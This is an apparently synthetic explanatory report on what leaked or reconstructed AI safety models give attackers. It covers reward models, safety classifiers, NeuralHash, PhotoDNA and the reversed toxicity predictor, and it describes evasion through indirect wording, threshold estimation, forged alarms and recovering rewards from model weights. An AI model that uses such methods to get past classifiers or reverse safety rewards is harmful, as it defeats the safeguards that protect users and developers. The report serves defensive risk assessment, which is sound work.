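# What Leaked or Reconstructed AI Safety Models Give Attackers, and How to Handle Them

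## What safety models are and four ways they can help an attacker

A safety model is a learned model that judges whether content or behaviour is acceptable. AI developers use safety models during training to push a larger system towards answers that people approve of, and after release to screen users' requests and the system's answers. A safety model's files can leak, and an outsider without them can sometimes build an approximate copy from the safety model's outputs. Anyone with the model or a copy has a description of what the developer counts as unsafe, and the developer has to judge how much that would help an attacker.

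### How the models work

A reward model scores responses, and developers use the scores to train another model towards high-scoring answers. Comparing two answers is easier than grading one, so developers collect comparisons: an annotator sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better. The usual way to learn from these choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives step by step. The reward model gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a number $r(x,y)$. The difference between two such numbers fixes the probability that people prefer the chosen response $y_c$ to the rejected response $y_r$:

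$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the penalty $-\log P$ small across the whole set of comparisons. If the chosen response scores 3 and the rejected one 1, the probability is about 0.88 and the penalty about 0.13. If the scores are reversed, the penalty is about 2.13. Scores of 103 and 101 would give the same result as 3 and 1, so a single raw score means little. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a reward model as a proxy and warns against reading its score as an absolute measure. The comparisons can also be flawed, since two reasonable annotators may disagree, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, and an annotator may prefer a wrong answer because it sounds confident.

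A safety classifier labels a request or response as allowed or blocked. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how the AI company Anthropic built one from written rules. The rules list permitted and restricted kinds of content, a language model writes examples of each, and the classifier learns from them. As the chat model answers, the classifier scores the answer at every token (a word or piece of a word) and cuts it off once the score passes a threshold.

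That step from score to verdict is common to nearly all safety classifiers. In the version that *OpenGuardrails* (2025) gives, the classifier computes one number for "safe" and another for "unsafe", converts them into a probability and compares it with a threshold $\tau$:

$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}} + e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}, \qquad \text{block if } p_{\text{unsafe}} \geq \tau$$

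The formula $p_{\text{unsafe}} = \sigma(z_{\text{unsafe}} - z_{\text{safe}})$ has the same form as the reward model's. This probability is the score, but users normally see only the verdict, allowed or blocked.

Chat models also refuse requests when no separate classifier screens them. In *Targeting Alignment*, Noirot Ferrand, Beugin and colleagues (2025) argue that safety training embeds a classifier inside the chat model itself, and they use access to the weights to extract it. Extraction means building an approximate working copy of a model, called a surrogate, from its answers or internals. *Safe Transformer* (2026) makes the embedded classifier visible by design, routing its decision through one internal switch. When the experimenters fixed the switch at "unsafe", the model refused every prompt. When they fixed it at "safe", the model answered 95.2% of safe prompts and refused 39.0%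 of unsafe ones, nearly the same as the model they started from.

The last kind of safety model, an inferred constraint, is a rule about what a system avoids, which an observer estimates by watching the system. It need not exist as a file. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the method with an expert crossing a grid. The learner is given the expert's goal, which is to take the shortest route, and plans the direct path, but the expert took a different one. The learner marks the part of its path that the expert never entered as forbidden and plans again, repeating this until the two routes match. Different combinations of goals and rules can produce the same route, so most methods avoid this ambiguity by assuming that the observer already knows the goal.

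### Errors and thresholds

A false negative is harmful content that a safety model allows, and a false positive is harmless content that it blocks. A jailbreak, meaning a prompt that gets a model to answer what it should refuse, exploits a false negative. *Safe Transformer* describes a false positive in which its classifier refused the routine programming question "How can I kill a Python process?" because of the word "kill". When that classifier made the decisions, the model refused 99.5% of unsafe prompts but answered only 32% of safe ones.

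Lowering the threshold makes a classifier stricter, so it misses less harm but blocks more harmless content. Raising it does the opposite. Many developers leave the threshold at 0.5, though *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) found that two well-known classifiers did best at around 0.1, on a measure that counts both kinds of error. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic researchers Cunningham, Wei and colleagues instead chose the threshold by its effect on users, setting it so that a classifier refuses 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats. They also tried two classifiers in sequence, where the first uses less compute and sends about a tenth of traffic to a more accurate second one. The first stage can have many false positives because they lead to a second check rather than a refusal. Their final two-stage system flagged 0.05% of production traffic.

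For some models, moving the threshold between zero and one changes almost nothing. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports on a classifier that reasons in words before it decides, and 99.8% of its scores were zero or one.

### What an attacker can see

An attacker can have one of four levels of access to a safety model. An attacker with the weights can run the model privately as often as they like and calculate how each change to an input affects the score. An attacker with access to scores can submit inputs and see the score for each, while one with access to verdicts sees only "allowed" or "blocked". An attacker limited to ordinary behaviour doesn't query the safety model and only observes what the wider system does.

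The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) draws similar distinctions in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It separates "white-box" attackers, who have full knowledge of a system, from "black-box" attackers, who can at most query it, and divides black-box attacks by whether the system returns scores or only final labels. Black-box access can be enough to fool a classifier, and recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to NIST. Much of the research behind that figure concerns images, though, and text classifiers may differ. An attacker can also develop an attack on a surrogate model and then use it on the real one. This is called transfer, and NIST links it to the observation that separately trained models learn overlapping decision boundaries.

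Each level includes the ones below it, except that a leaked weights file might not contain the threshold, which the operator sets at deployment.

### The model's boundary and the boundary of harm

Someone who has a safety model's weights and threshold can determine exactly which content it flags. They can also use the model to judge which content is dangerous, but only as accurately as it learned to make that distinction.

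The two can differ widely. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3, a widely used safety classifier from Meta, on a curated set of policy violations. It missed 15% of them and wrongly blocked 9% of acceptable content. The same classifier missed 46% of instructions that an attacker plants in material an AI agent will read, while wrongly blocking acceptable content at about the same rate. Meta had built it to recognise harmful content, which planted instructions often don't contain.

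A classifier can miss the very harms it was built to catch when a request is worded indirectly. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) took 647 harmful requests and compared versions that had the same intent but stated it more or less bluntly. Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the bluntest versions and 15% of the most indirect. The chat model under test had the same weakness, answering 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones. Anyone using this classifier's boundary to learn which requests are dangerous would therefore learn mostly about blunt wording.

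Karne's result matters for a leak because a gap in the classifier is more useful to an attacker if the chat model behind it tends to answer the requests the classifier misses. But an attacker can find these gaps through ordinary rewording, without a leaked file. The file's uplift, the extra success an attacker has with it than without it, may then be small. Retraining can also partly close the gap. When Karne retrained another classifier on requests in all three wordings, along with harmless text in matching wordings, its detection rate on requests that the chat model answers rose from 24% to 89%.

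There is also no single agreed boundary of harm for a model to learn. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that the social network X permits labelled adult content that some Reddit communities prohibit. The paper sorts 4,000 test items into five grades of severity and defines three policies. The strict one allows only benign items, and the loose one allows everything up to moderate severity. A classifier's judgement of an item can therefore be right under one policy and wrong under another. A leaked model shows where one organisation drew the line at one time.

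### Four uses, in one small example

An attacker can use a safety model in four ways. Evasion means getting harmful content judged safe. Reversal means using the model as a guide towards what its developers trained it to penalise. Disclosure means recovering protected content from the model, such as a confidential list. Forged alarms are harmless inputs chosen to trigger the model.

Suppose a company runs a classifier in front of its staff assistant. The classifier blocks harmful requests and any mention of certain unreleased products, whose codenames the company keeps on a confidential list. The items and scores below are invented, and the blocking threshold is 0.5.

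| Item | Truly harmful? | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Question about which cleaning products to store apart | No | 0.38 | Allowed |
| 2. Question about killing a Python process | No | 0.62 | Blocked |
| 3. Lunch invitation that mentions a listed codename | No | 0.91 | Blocked |
| 4. Request for a threatening letter to a neighbour | Yes | 0.55 | Blocked |
| 5. Blunt request for help with a fraud | Yes | 0.97 | Blocked |
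| 6. The same fraud request, worded indirectly | Yes | 0.34 | Allowed |

Judged by whether messages are harmful, the classifier wrongly allows item 6 (a false negative) and wrongly blocks items 2 and 3 (false positives). Item 3 is a false positive because a lunch invitation is harmless, even though the company wants it blocked.

For evasion, what matters most is how far the harmful items score from the threshold. Item 6 already passes. Item 4 is only 0.05 above the threshold and needs the least change to pass, while item 5 is far above it. An attacker can see this difference between items 4 and 5 from their scores, but not from verdicts alone. At a threshold of 0.3, the classifier catches all three items, item 6 by 0.04. At 0.7, item 4 passes unchanged.

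Reversing a safety model depends on how it ranks items, so the threshold doesn't matter to an attacker who has the scores. From highest score to lowest, the items are 5, 3, 2, 4, 1, 6. Item 5 is harmful, but the next two are a lunch invitation and a programming question, and item 6, which asks for the same thing as item 5, comes last. A reversed model leads the attacker to whatever it scores as bad, which only partly matches what is harmful.

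*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a bug that reversed the sign of a reward during training. A reversed reward usually yields incoherent text, but the same bug also kept the language natural, so the result was "not gibberish but maximally bad output". *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, describes a group that deliberately inverted a toxicity score in a drug-design system and had tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules in under six hours. This is good evidence that a search can easily be redirected, but because nobody made or tested the molecules, it is weak evidence about how dangerous they were.

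Item 3 illustrates disclosure. A lunch invitation should score close to zero, so a score of 0.91 suggests that something in it is on a list. An attacker could infer the same from the verdict at a threshold of 0.5 or 0.7. At 0.3, the classifier blocks all six items, so only the score singles out the codename. Training data can also leak from a model in more general ways. NIST's taxonomy covers attacks that infer whether a particular record was in the training set and attacks that reconstruct its contents.

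An attacker can forge alarms with any harmless content the model blocks, here items 2 and 3. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 adds item 1, and raising it to 0.7 leaves only item 3. An operator who lowers the threshold to prevent evasion therefore gives attackers more content to forge alarms with. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) shows that an attacker can deny a user service by repeatedly triggering a safeguard against that user's legitimate requests.

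NIST classifies attacks on predictive models by the attacker's goal, and three of these uses fit its categories. Evasion violates a system's integrity, disclosure violates its privacy, and forged alarms violate its availability. Reversal fits none of these categories because the attacker leaves the safety model working as its developers intended.

### Publish, share or withhold

Whoever is responsible for a safety model has to decide whether to publish it, share it with some people, such as vetted researchers, or withhold it. OpenAI released the weights of two safety classifiers in October 2025. *OpenAI's new safety tools* (Nolan, 2025) quotes the AI safety researcher David Krueger as saying that doing so "can help attackers as well as defenders". Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic published their method but left out certain details to protect the system.

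Security researchers have long distrusted secrecy. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) supports them with a proof that, in a game-theoretic model, malicious hackers are more likely to be the first to find a flaw in a closed system than in an open one. The argument relies on well-meaning people finding flaws and getting them fixed. It fits evasion and forged alarms, where a developer can retrain the model on the errors that outsiders report. It fits the other two uses poorly, because a patch can't make a published codename secret again, and a model that ranks harm accurately has no flaw to report.

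## Which files to list, and what past exposures gave away

An organisation that runs a safety model holds many files besides the model's weights, and several of them can help an attacker on their own. Before deciding what to protect, the organisation needs an inventory that records which of the four uses each file serves and whether replacing the file after a leak would help.

Replacing an exposed model helps only against attacks that need the live system to match the stolen copy. Evasion and forged alarms depend on that match, so inputs an attacker prepared on an old classifier may stop working once the developer retrains it. Replacement doesn't prevent reversal or disclosure. A stolen reward model, for example, ranks answers just as well after the developer has trained a new one.

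### The inventory

The entries below are judgements based on how each item works, and only some of them have a documented case behind them.

| Item | Uses it serves | Does replacing it help? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model weights | Mainly reversal; some help with evasion | Not against reversal |
| Safety classifier weights | Evasion and forged alarms; reversal, if the ranking is accurate | Partly, because some attacks transfer to the new version |
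| Thresholds | Evasion and forged alarms | Yes, quickly, but the new value changes the error rates |
| Preference and red-team data | Disclosure, evasion and reversal | No, though the developer can fix the weaknesses it records |
| Written policies | Evasion, through gaps; some disclosure | Partly, once the developer has retrained the classifier to match |
| Hidden concept, word or hash lists | Disclosure, forged alarms and evasion | Not for entries that are already out |
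| Internal probes | Evasion and forged alarms, for someone who also has the main model | Usually, because probes are cheap to retrain |
| Copies on users' devices | The same as the original | Slowly, as users install updates |
| Old versions | The same as the original, less whatever has changed since | No, because the old copy is already out of service |

Developers usually use reward models only during training, so the weights reveal little about what a live filter will block. But reward models can rank any set of answers, which is what reversal requires. They could also help with evasion indirectly. A chat model may have learned to give some bad answers because the reward model wrongly scored them highly, and someone with the weights can look for such errors.

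Developers often use classifiers outside the live system too. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on openness and AI safety, describes "online" use, to screen requests and answers, and "offline" use, to choose training data and guide a model's design. If they use one classifier for both, replacing the live copy doesn't remove its errors from the models whose training data it filtered. The proceedings add that online filtering produces evidence of how people get past a classifier. Logs of that evidence belong in the inventory beside the red-team data, which records testers' attempts to get harmful output.

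A leak of preference or red-team data is the hardest to recover from. The data can contain rejected answers and successful attacks in plain text, and an attacker can train a new model on it without access to the developer's model. Chemistry has a similar problem with public data. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* lists research on toxicity and flammability among the possible routes to misuse, now that anyone with a computer and basic coding skills can apply machine learning to chemistry.

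A written policy is often less sensitive, because most of its categories are easy to guess. Willison (2024), a software developer, quotes what appear to be Apple's instructions to a language model that screens requests for images. The instructions list twelve categories, including gore, nudity and weapons, and few readers would be surprised by any of them. An attacker would learn more from a missing category.

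Exposing a hidden list can hurt its owner's reputation more than its security. GitHub shipped its programming assistant Copilot with a list of 1,170 banned words, stored as hashes (numbers computed from the words) to hide them. NYU's *Banned* reports that the computer scientist Brendan Dolan-Gavitt found the list, which included "Israel", "communist" and "liberal". He thought some entries were there more to avoid embarrassment than to protect users.

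An internal probe is a small classifier that reads a larger model's activations, the numbers that model computes as it processes text. The probe is of little use without the larger model, but an attacker who has both can test inputs against them in private. Thresholds also matter most in combination with other files. Someone with a classifier's weights can compute scores and compare them with the live system's verdicts to estimate a threshold that the operator has kept secret or recently changed.

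Anyone who owns a device can get at the weights of the models stored on it. Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, examined the hundreds of models that Apple ships in its operating systems. They found nine versions of Apple's model format in use at once, and models that differed in design between regions, so one inventory entry may cover many files. They also ran Apple's text-message classifiers on ten phishing messages of their own, and the classifiers labelled eight or nine of them as transactional, the category for messages such as receipts. The sample was small, and the researchers didn't check where the messages would appear in a user's inbox, but anyone with a copy of the classifiers can run such a test without Apple noticing. *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025) uses Google's classifier for sensitive images, which runs on Android phones, to show that someone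 with access to a device can extract such a model and attack it.

Outsiders can rebuild a model from its outputs, as researchers did with an email filter from the security company Proofpoint, so an inventory of files doesn't cover every way a model can be exposed.

### The Stable Diffusion image filter

Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion to the public on 22 August 2022, only three days after the developers added a safety filter. They published the filter's code but disguised the list of concepts it blocked. Rando, Paleka and colleagues were reading that code by 29 September and went on to recover almost the whole list (*Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, 2022).

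The filter uses CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP turns each generated picture into a vector $v$, a long list of numbers. The filter's files contain 17 more vectors, $c_1$ to $c_{17}$, which CLIP produced from words or short phrases. The filter blacks out the picture if its similarity to any of these concepts exceeds that concept's threshold $\tau_i$:

$$\frac{v \cdot c_i}{\lVert v \rVert \, \lVert c_i \rVert} > \tau_i$$

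Three more vectors represent "special care" concepts. When a picture is close to one of them, the filter lowers all 17 thresholds, which makes it stricter.

The program shipped with the vectors and thresholds but not the words. Leaving out the words gave little protection, because CLIP always turns the same word into the same vector and few words are likely to be on such a list, so an outsider can guess words and check them. Rando and colleagues compare this to recovering a bad password. They identified 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and found near-perfect matches for the other two. Of the three special-care concepts, they identified two exactly and the third closely. After publishing, they learned that LAION, an organisation that publishes open datasets for AI, already had a plain version of the list online in a repository that nobody had linked to the filter.

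All 17 concepts concerned nudity or sex, and the three special-care concepts described children. None covered violence or gore. Because the special-care concepts only made the filter stricter about the 17, they did nothing to stop violent images of children. The filter was also unreliable on nudity and sex. In one test it blocked 8 of 15 harmless pictures of Donald Trump in a swimsuit, but none when the subject was Joe Biden.

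The developers acknowledged that the filter was far from perfect. They said they had disguised the concepts to limit users' exposure to explicit content. Rando and colleagues accepted that reason but thought the secrecy did more harm than good. People were building applications on Stable Diffusion without knowing that its filter allowed violence, so they had no reason to add their own filter for violence. Users also couldn't check whether a hidden list served some other purpose, such as censorship. The researchers asked developers to document what a filter covers, keep a public record of its known failures, and name a contact for people who find new ones.

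Recovering the list probably gave attackers very little. The researchers found the gap on violence just by generating images, and they could get sexual content past the filter without knowing the concepts. Anyone running the program on their own computer could remove the filter. The list was more useful to application developers, who could now see which protections they had to add themselves.

### Apple's NeuralHash and Microsoft's PhotoDNA

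In August 2021 Apple announced a plan to detect known child sexual abuse images among the photos users upload to iCloud. The plan relied on NeuralHash, a learned model that turns a picture into a 96-bit hash. Two copies of a picture should get the same hash even if one is resized or cropped. Each device would compare a photo's hash with an encrypted list of hashes from child-safety organisations.

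In a review of the plan's security, Apple (2021) stated that it had not trained NeuralHash on abuse images and that the model could not recognise new ones. Only the list determined which pictures were forbidden. Without the list, NeuralHash only compares pictures, and an attacker can't reverse it to find out what abuse images look like.

The plan also had several checks after a match. Apple's servers could not decrypt anything about an account's matches until the account had about 30. A second hash, run only on the servers, would then test the matches again, and a person would look at reduced copies of the pictures before Apple reported anyone.

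On 18 August, about two weeks after the announcement, a developer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar published a working version of NeuralHash. Ygvar had rebuilt it from code in iOS 14.3, according to MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version*. Within hours, another user produced a collision, two clearly different images with the same hash.

Apple replied, according to Vice's *Apple Defends Its Anti-Child Abuse Imagery Tech After Claims of Hash Collisions*, that the code was a generic version, not the final one, that it had never meant the algorithm to be secret, and that its later checks allowed for collisions. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, expected the final version to have collisions too. Nicholas Weaver, a researcher at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley, thought an attacker could at most "annoy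 Apple's response team with garbage images".

The Educated Guesswork blog post *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* made the fullest argument that the collision mattered little. To forge an alarm, an attacker needs a hash from the list as well as the algorithm, and Apple had encrypted the list. The blogger expected some hashes to get out anyway, but an attacker would still have to get past the second hash and the human reviewers. Evasion was harder to prevent, because someone with the algorithm can check whether editing a picture has changed its hash. But the plan only covered photos being uploaded to iCloud, so anyone could avoid it by turning uploads off. The argument is convincing for Apple's plan, but it would be weaker for scanning that users can't switch off.

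Later evidence favours Green's view of the algorithm. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (USENIX Security 2026), Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel ran NeuralHash on 202,599 celebrity portraits. An ideal 96-bit hash should produce its first accidental collision after about $2^{48}$ (280 trillion) pictures, but NeuralHash produced one after about 70,000 portraits. The researchers found 12 collisions between different-looking portraits, and none in a separate set of pictures without people. NeuralHash also gave different hashes to roughly two thirds of the pictures that should have matched a near-duplicate.

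To estimate what would happen with more pictures, they calculated how long an ideal hash would be if it produced the same number of collisions. When $q$ pictures out of $N$ share a hash with a different picture, that length in bits is approximately

$$n' \approx \log_2 \frac{N^2}{q}$$

In the portrait test, 24 pictures shared a hash with a different picture. NeuralHash therefore distinguishes portraits about as well as an ideal hash of about 31 bits, a third of NeuralHash's actual length. A portrait would falsely match at least one of a million others about 0.06% of the time.

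Apple had measured a much lower rate in a different test, which compared 100 million ordinary photos with the hashes of known abuse images and found three false matches. To be cautious, it assumed a rate of one in a million. At that rate, an account with 100,000 photos would have 0.1 false matches on average, far below the threshold of 30, but at 0.06% it would have 60. This is a worst case, since it assumes a list of a million faces and an account containing only portraits. Even so, the protection Apple expected from its threshold depends heavily on what people photograph.

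Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel had no access to abuse images, and the portraits they used mostly show white people facing the camera, so error rates in real use may differ. Roboflow's *NeuralHash Collisions* had already reported two accidental NeuralHash collisions in 2021, among the varied pictures in the public collection ImageNet, although Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel describe theirs as the first. The error rate in that earlier test was plausibly similar to Apple's, which suggests that faces are the main problem.

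Apple reproduced all of the 2026 results and said it was investigating solutions. An apparently newer version of NeuralHash has been on Macs since early 2024, and Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found that its false-match rates were very similar to the older version's. This version therefore had not removed the weakness, although outsiders can't tell whether it is the "final" version that Apple had in mind in 2021.

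By then Apple had dropped the scanning plan, for reasons that had little to do with the leaked code. In a letter to the Heat Initiative, a child-safety campaign, Apple (2023) argued that scanning private photos would create new openings for data thieves and could lead to demands for wider surveillance. The letter mentioned innocent people whom other companies' systems had wrongly flagged, but it did not mention the NeuralHash collisions. NeuralHash is still on Apple's devices, and Apple hasn't disclosed what the software now does.

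Microsoft took the opposite approach with PhotoDNA, an older image-matching function that hundreds of companies use. Engineers designed it by hand, so it isn't a learned model. Microsoft never published the algorithm, but leaked code let outsiders run it. PhotoDNA treats two pictures as the same when the distance between their hashes is below a threshold. Microsoft keeps the threshold secret, so Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel used two values from earlier research. At 150, PhotoDNA made one false match among the portraits and missed 24% of the near-duplicates. At 175, it made 32 false matches and missed 18%. The European Commission had cited an estimate of no more than one false positive in 50 billion.

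Keeping PhotoDNA secret delayed outside testing but did not make it accurate. *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, March 2026) gave a mathematical description that reproduces PhotoDNA's outputs. It showed that anyone with this description can forge matches, avoid detection and recover the rough shapes in a picture from its hash. An organisation that holds a list of image hashes should therefore treat the list as containing some information about the images.

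### The reversed toxicity predictor

The best-known case of reversal, the drug-design search mentioned earlier, involved no leak. In 2020 the organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug company in North Carolina, to speak about the misuse of AI. Sean Ekins, the chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, decided to try misusing their own software. They published the result in 2022, and Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* describes it.

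The software combines a generator, which proposes molecules, with predictors that score them. Normally, predicted toxicity lowers a molecule's score, which steers the generator away from toxic molecules. Ekins and Urbina made predicted toxicity raise the score instead. They ran the program overnight on a 2015 Mac, and it produced 40,000 candidates in under six hours. Some were known chemical weapons. Many others were new, and the software predicted that some of these would be more toxic than a notorious nerve agent.

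Ekins and Urbina neither made nor tested any of the molecules, so their toxicity remains a prediction. They also chose not to narrow the list further by computer. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, objected that past weapons programmes had shown "time and again" that what seems possible in theory may fail in practice.

The 40,000 figure is also doubtful for a statistical reason. A search for the highest predicted toxicity will also pick up harmless molecules that the predictor badly overrates. The known weapons among the candidates are evidence that the predictor had learned something real, but they would help an attacker least because other people had already discovered them.

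Elana Fertig, a researcher at Johns Hopkins, thought that producing so many candidates so quickly could still speed up weapons development. The study doesn't settle this disagreement. That would require comparing people with and without the software as they worked well beyond a list of candidates, which nobody could responsibly do with real weapons.

Ekins and Urbina warned others, briefed the White House's science office, and proposed controls on similar software, including checks on users' credentials and limits on how many molecules each user could generate. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thought regulation was premature without evidence that the technology could readily help someone develop a weapon. The proposals also have a practical limit, because the company had used open-source data and a capable outsider could train a similar predictor without access to the company's.

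### How the exposures compare

| | Stable Diffusion filter | NeuralHash | Toxicity predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders obtained | Concept list, thresholds and code | The model, without the list of abuse-image hashes | Nothing, because the owner ran the test |
| Speed | Weeks from release to recovery of the list | Hours from publication to the first collision | Under six hours of computing |
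| Use it demonstrated | Disclosure | A step towards forged alarms | Reversal |
| What else an attacker needed | Nothing | Listed hashes, about 30 matches, and a way past the later checks | A generator, then a way to make and test the molecules |

Only the toxicity study demonstrates reversal, and it needed a generator to propose molecules for the predictor to rank. A reward model likewise scores answers but doesn't write them, so an attacker would have to pair it with a language model. Anyone can download a capable one. The stolen reward model might not improve on what that language model already produces, though. That depends on how accurately the reward model ranks harm in text, which the toxicity study didn't test.

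How quickly each exposure was exploited is a poor guide to how serious it was. The first NeuralHash collision took hours, but an attacker would still have needed much more to get an innocent person reported, because Apple had kept the list of hashes encrypted and the second hash on its servers. The Stable Diffusion list took longer to recover, but its developers had shipped every other part of the filter with it. An inventory should therefore also record what else an attacker would need to use each item, and whether the organisation stores those things in the same place.

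## What behaviour alone reveals about rewards and constraints

A developer can keep a reward model's file private and still reveal much of what it contains, because reward models are used to change another model's behaviour. Someone who can compare that behaviour before and after training can calculate how the reward model ranks different answers. If they can see only the trained system, they have to infer its rewards or rules from what it does, and many different rewards usually fit that behaviour.

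### Calculating a reward from two models

Reward training starts from a model that developers have usually already taught to follow instructions. They train it to give answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Without the penalty, the model could end up giving answers unlike any that the reward model learned from, and the scores for those answers are unreliable.

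Let $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the base model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ the same probability for the model in training. For each prompt, the aim is to find the $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

The left sum is the average reward, and the right sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for this difference.

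Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the solution, which was already well known. The key step, which also appears in the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), is to combine the two sums into one divergence. Define a new set of probabilities

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

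where $Z(x)$ just makes the probabilities add up to one. The quantity to maximise then becomes

$$-\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Training can't change $Z(x)$, which depends only on the base model and the reward. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match. The best possible model is therefore $\pi^*$, whose probabilities are the base model's multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescaled to sum to 1.

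Taking logarithms turns this around and gives the reward in terms of the two models:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

An outsider can't easily compute $Z(x)$ because it is a sum over every possible response. But $Z(x)$ is the same for all responses to one prompt, so it cancels when the outsider subtracts one response's reward from another's.

Suppose that, for one harmful request, the base model refuses with probability 0.80 and complies with probability 0.20. After training with $\beta = 0.1$, the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01. If refusing and complying are each a single answer, the reward gap between them is

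$$0.1 \times \left[\ln\frac{0.99}{0.80} - \ln\frac{0.01}{0.20}\right] = 0.1 \times [0.213 + 2.996] \approx 0.32$$

As a check, a gap of 0.32 should multiply the odds of refusing by $\exp(3.2)$, or about 25, which matches the rise from 4:1 to 99:1.

An outsider who doesn't know $\beta$ gets the gaps in unknown units. If $\beta$ were actually 0.05, every gap would be half as large, but the answers would rank the same. Reversal depends mainly on that ranking.

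Not knowing the constant for each prompt also hinders an attacker little, because a single raw score means little even in a stolen reward model. Without the constant, an outsider can't compare the scores of answers to different prompts. But the gap between the scores for refusing and complying is still comparable across prompts, so someone with both models could sort requests by how strongly the reward favoured refusal.

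Rafailov and colleagues used this relationship to remove the separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimisation, trains the chat model directly on people's comparisons. The reward exists only as the ratio between the final model and the base model, so a developer who trains this way has no reward model to withhold. Whatever the method, a developer who publishes the weights of both a chat model and its base model has published an estimate of the reward differences. An inventory of sensitive files should therefore include the base model that reward training started from, even if it seems obsolete.

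### When the calculation fails

The calculation needs the instruction-following model as its base, but developers often publish only the raw model, which has just learned to predict text, and the finished chat model. Suppose the raw model refuses the request above with probability 0.30. Using it as the base would give a gap of 0.54 instead of 0.32, because the calculation would attribute the effect of instruction training to the reward. Rafailov and colleagues had a similar problem when they used public comparison data without having the model that had produced the answers. They trained a substitute on the preferred answers, which reduced the mismatch but was not guaranteed to remove it.

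Without access to the base model, an outsider can't tell whether an answer is rare because it earned a low reward or because it was already unlikely before reward training. For example, a chat model seldom answers English questions in Latin, but that doesn't mean its developers penalised Latin.

If the probabilities are hidden, an outsider can estimate them by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. With 1,000 answers from each model in the example, the estimated gap would have a standard error of about 0.03, which is precise enough to be useful. Counting works much less well for specific answers, since a model may never write the same long paragraph twice. The outsider has to group answers into types, such as refusals and compliant answers, and estimate a kind of average reward for each type. This average gives far more weight to high-scoring answers. At $\beta = 0.1$,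 an answer that scores 0.3 higher counts about 20 times as much. The average for compliant answers therefore mostly reflects the mildest ones, which makes it less useful to an attacker who wants to reverse the reward to find the worst.

Training that stops short of the optimum causes a different error. If the model in the example had reached only 0.95 and 0.05, the implied gap would be 0.16, half the true value. Reward training usually learns from answers that the model produces as it trains, so it has little effect on answers the model hardly ever gives. The implied reward is therefore least reliable for rare answers, which may include the most harmful. The error would matter little if training moved every answer the same fraction of the way to the optimum, because the answers would keep their ranking. Developers also often train on several rewards, such as one for correct mathematics and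 one for safety, and the calculation can only recover their combined effect.

The formula also depends on the kind of penalty. *Reinforcement Learning* mentions recent work that favours a different measure of drift, for which the formula above would give wrong answers. With some penalties, part of the reward can't be recovered from behaviour at all. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) compares two penalties in a choice between actions worth 0 and 2. With a penalty similar to KL, the system takes the better action 88% of the time, and an observer can recover the gap of 2 from the odds. With a penalty based on squares, the system always takes the better action, and the observer learns only that the gap is at least 1.

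### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Inferring a reward from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out methods for it in their 2000 paper, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They called its main difficulty degeneracy, meaning that many different rewards make the same behaviour optimal. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, since no action is then better than another. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. That rule selects a single reward, but not necessarily the one the system was pursuing.

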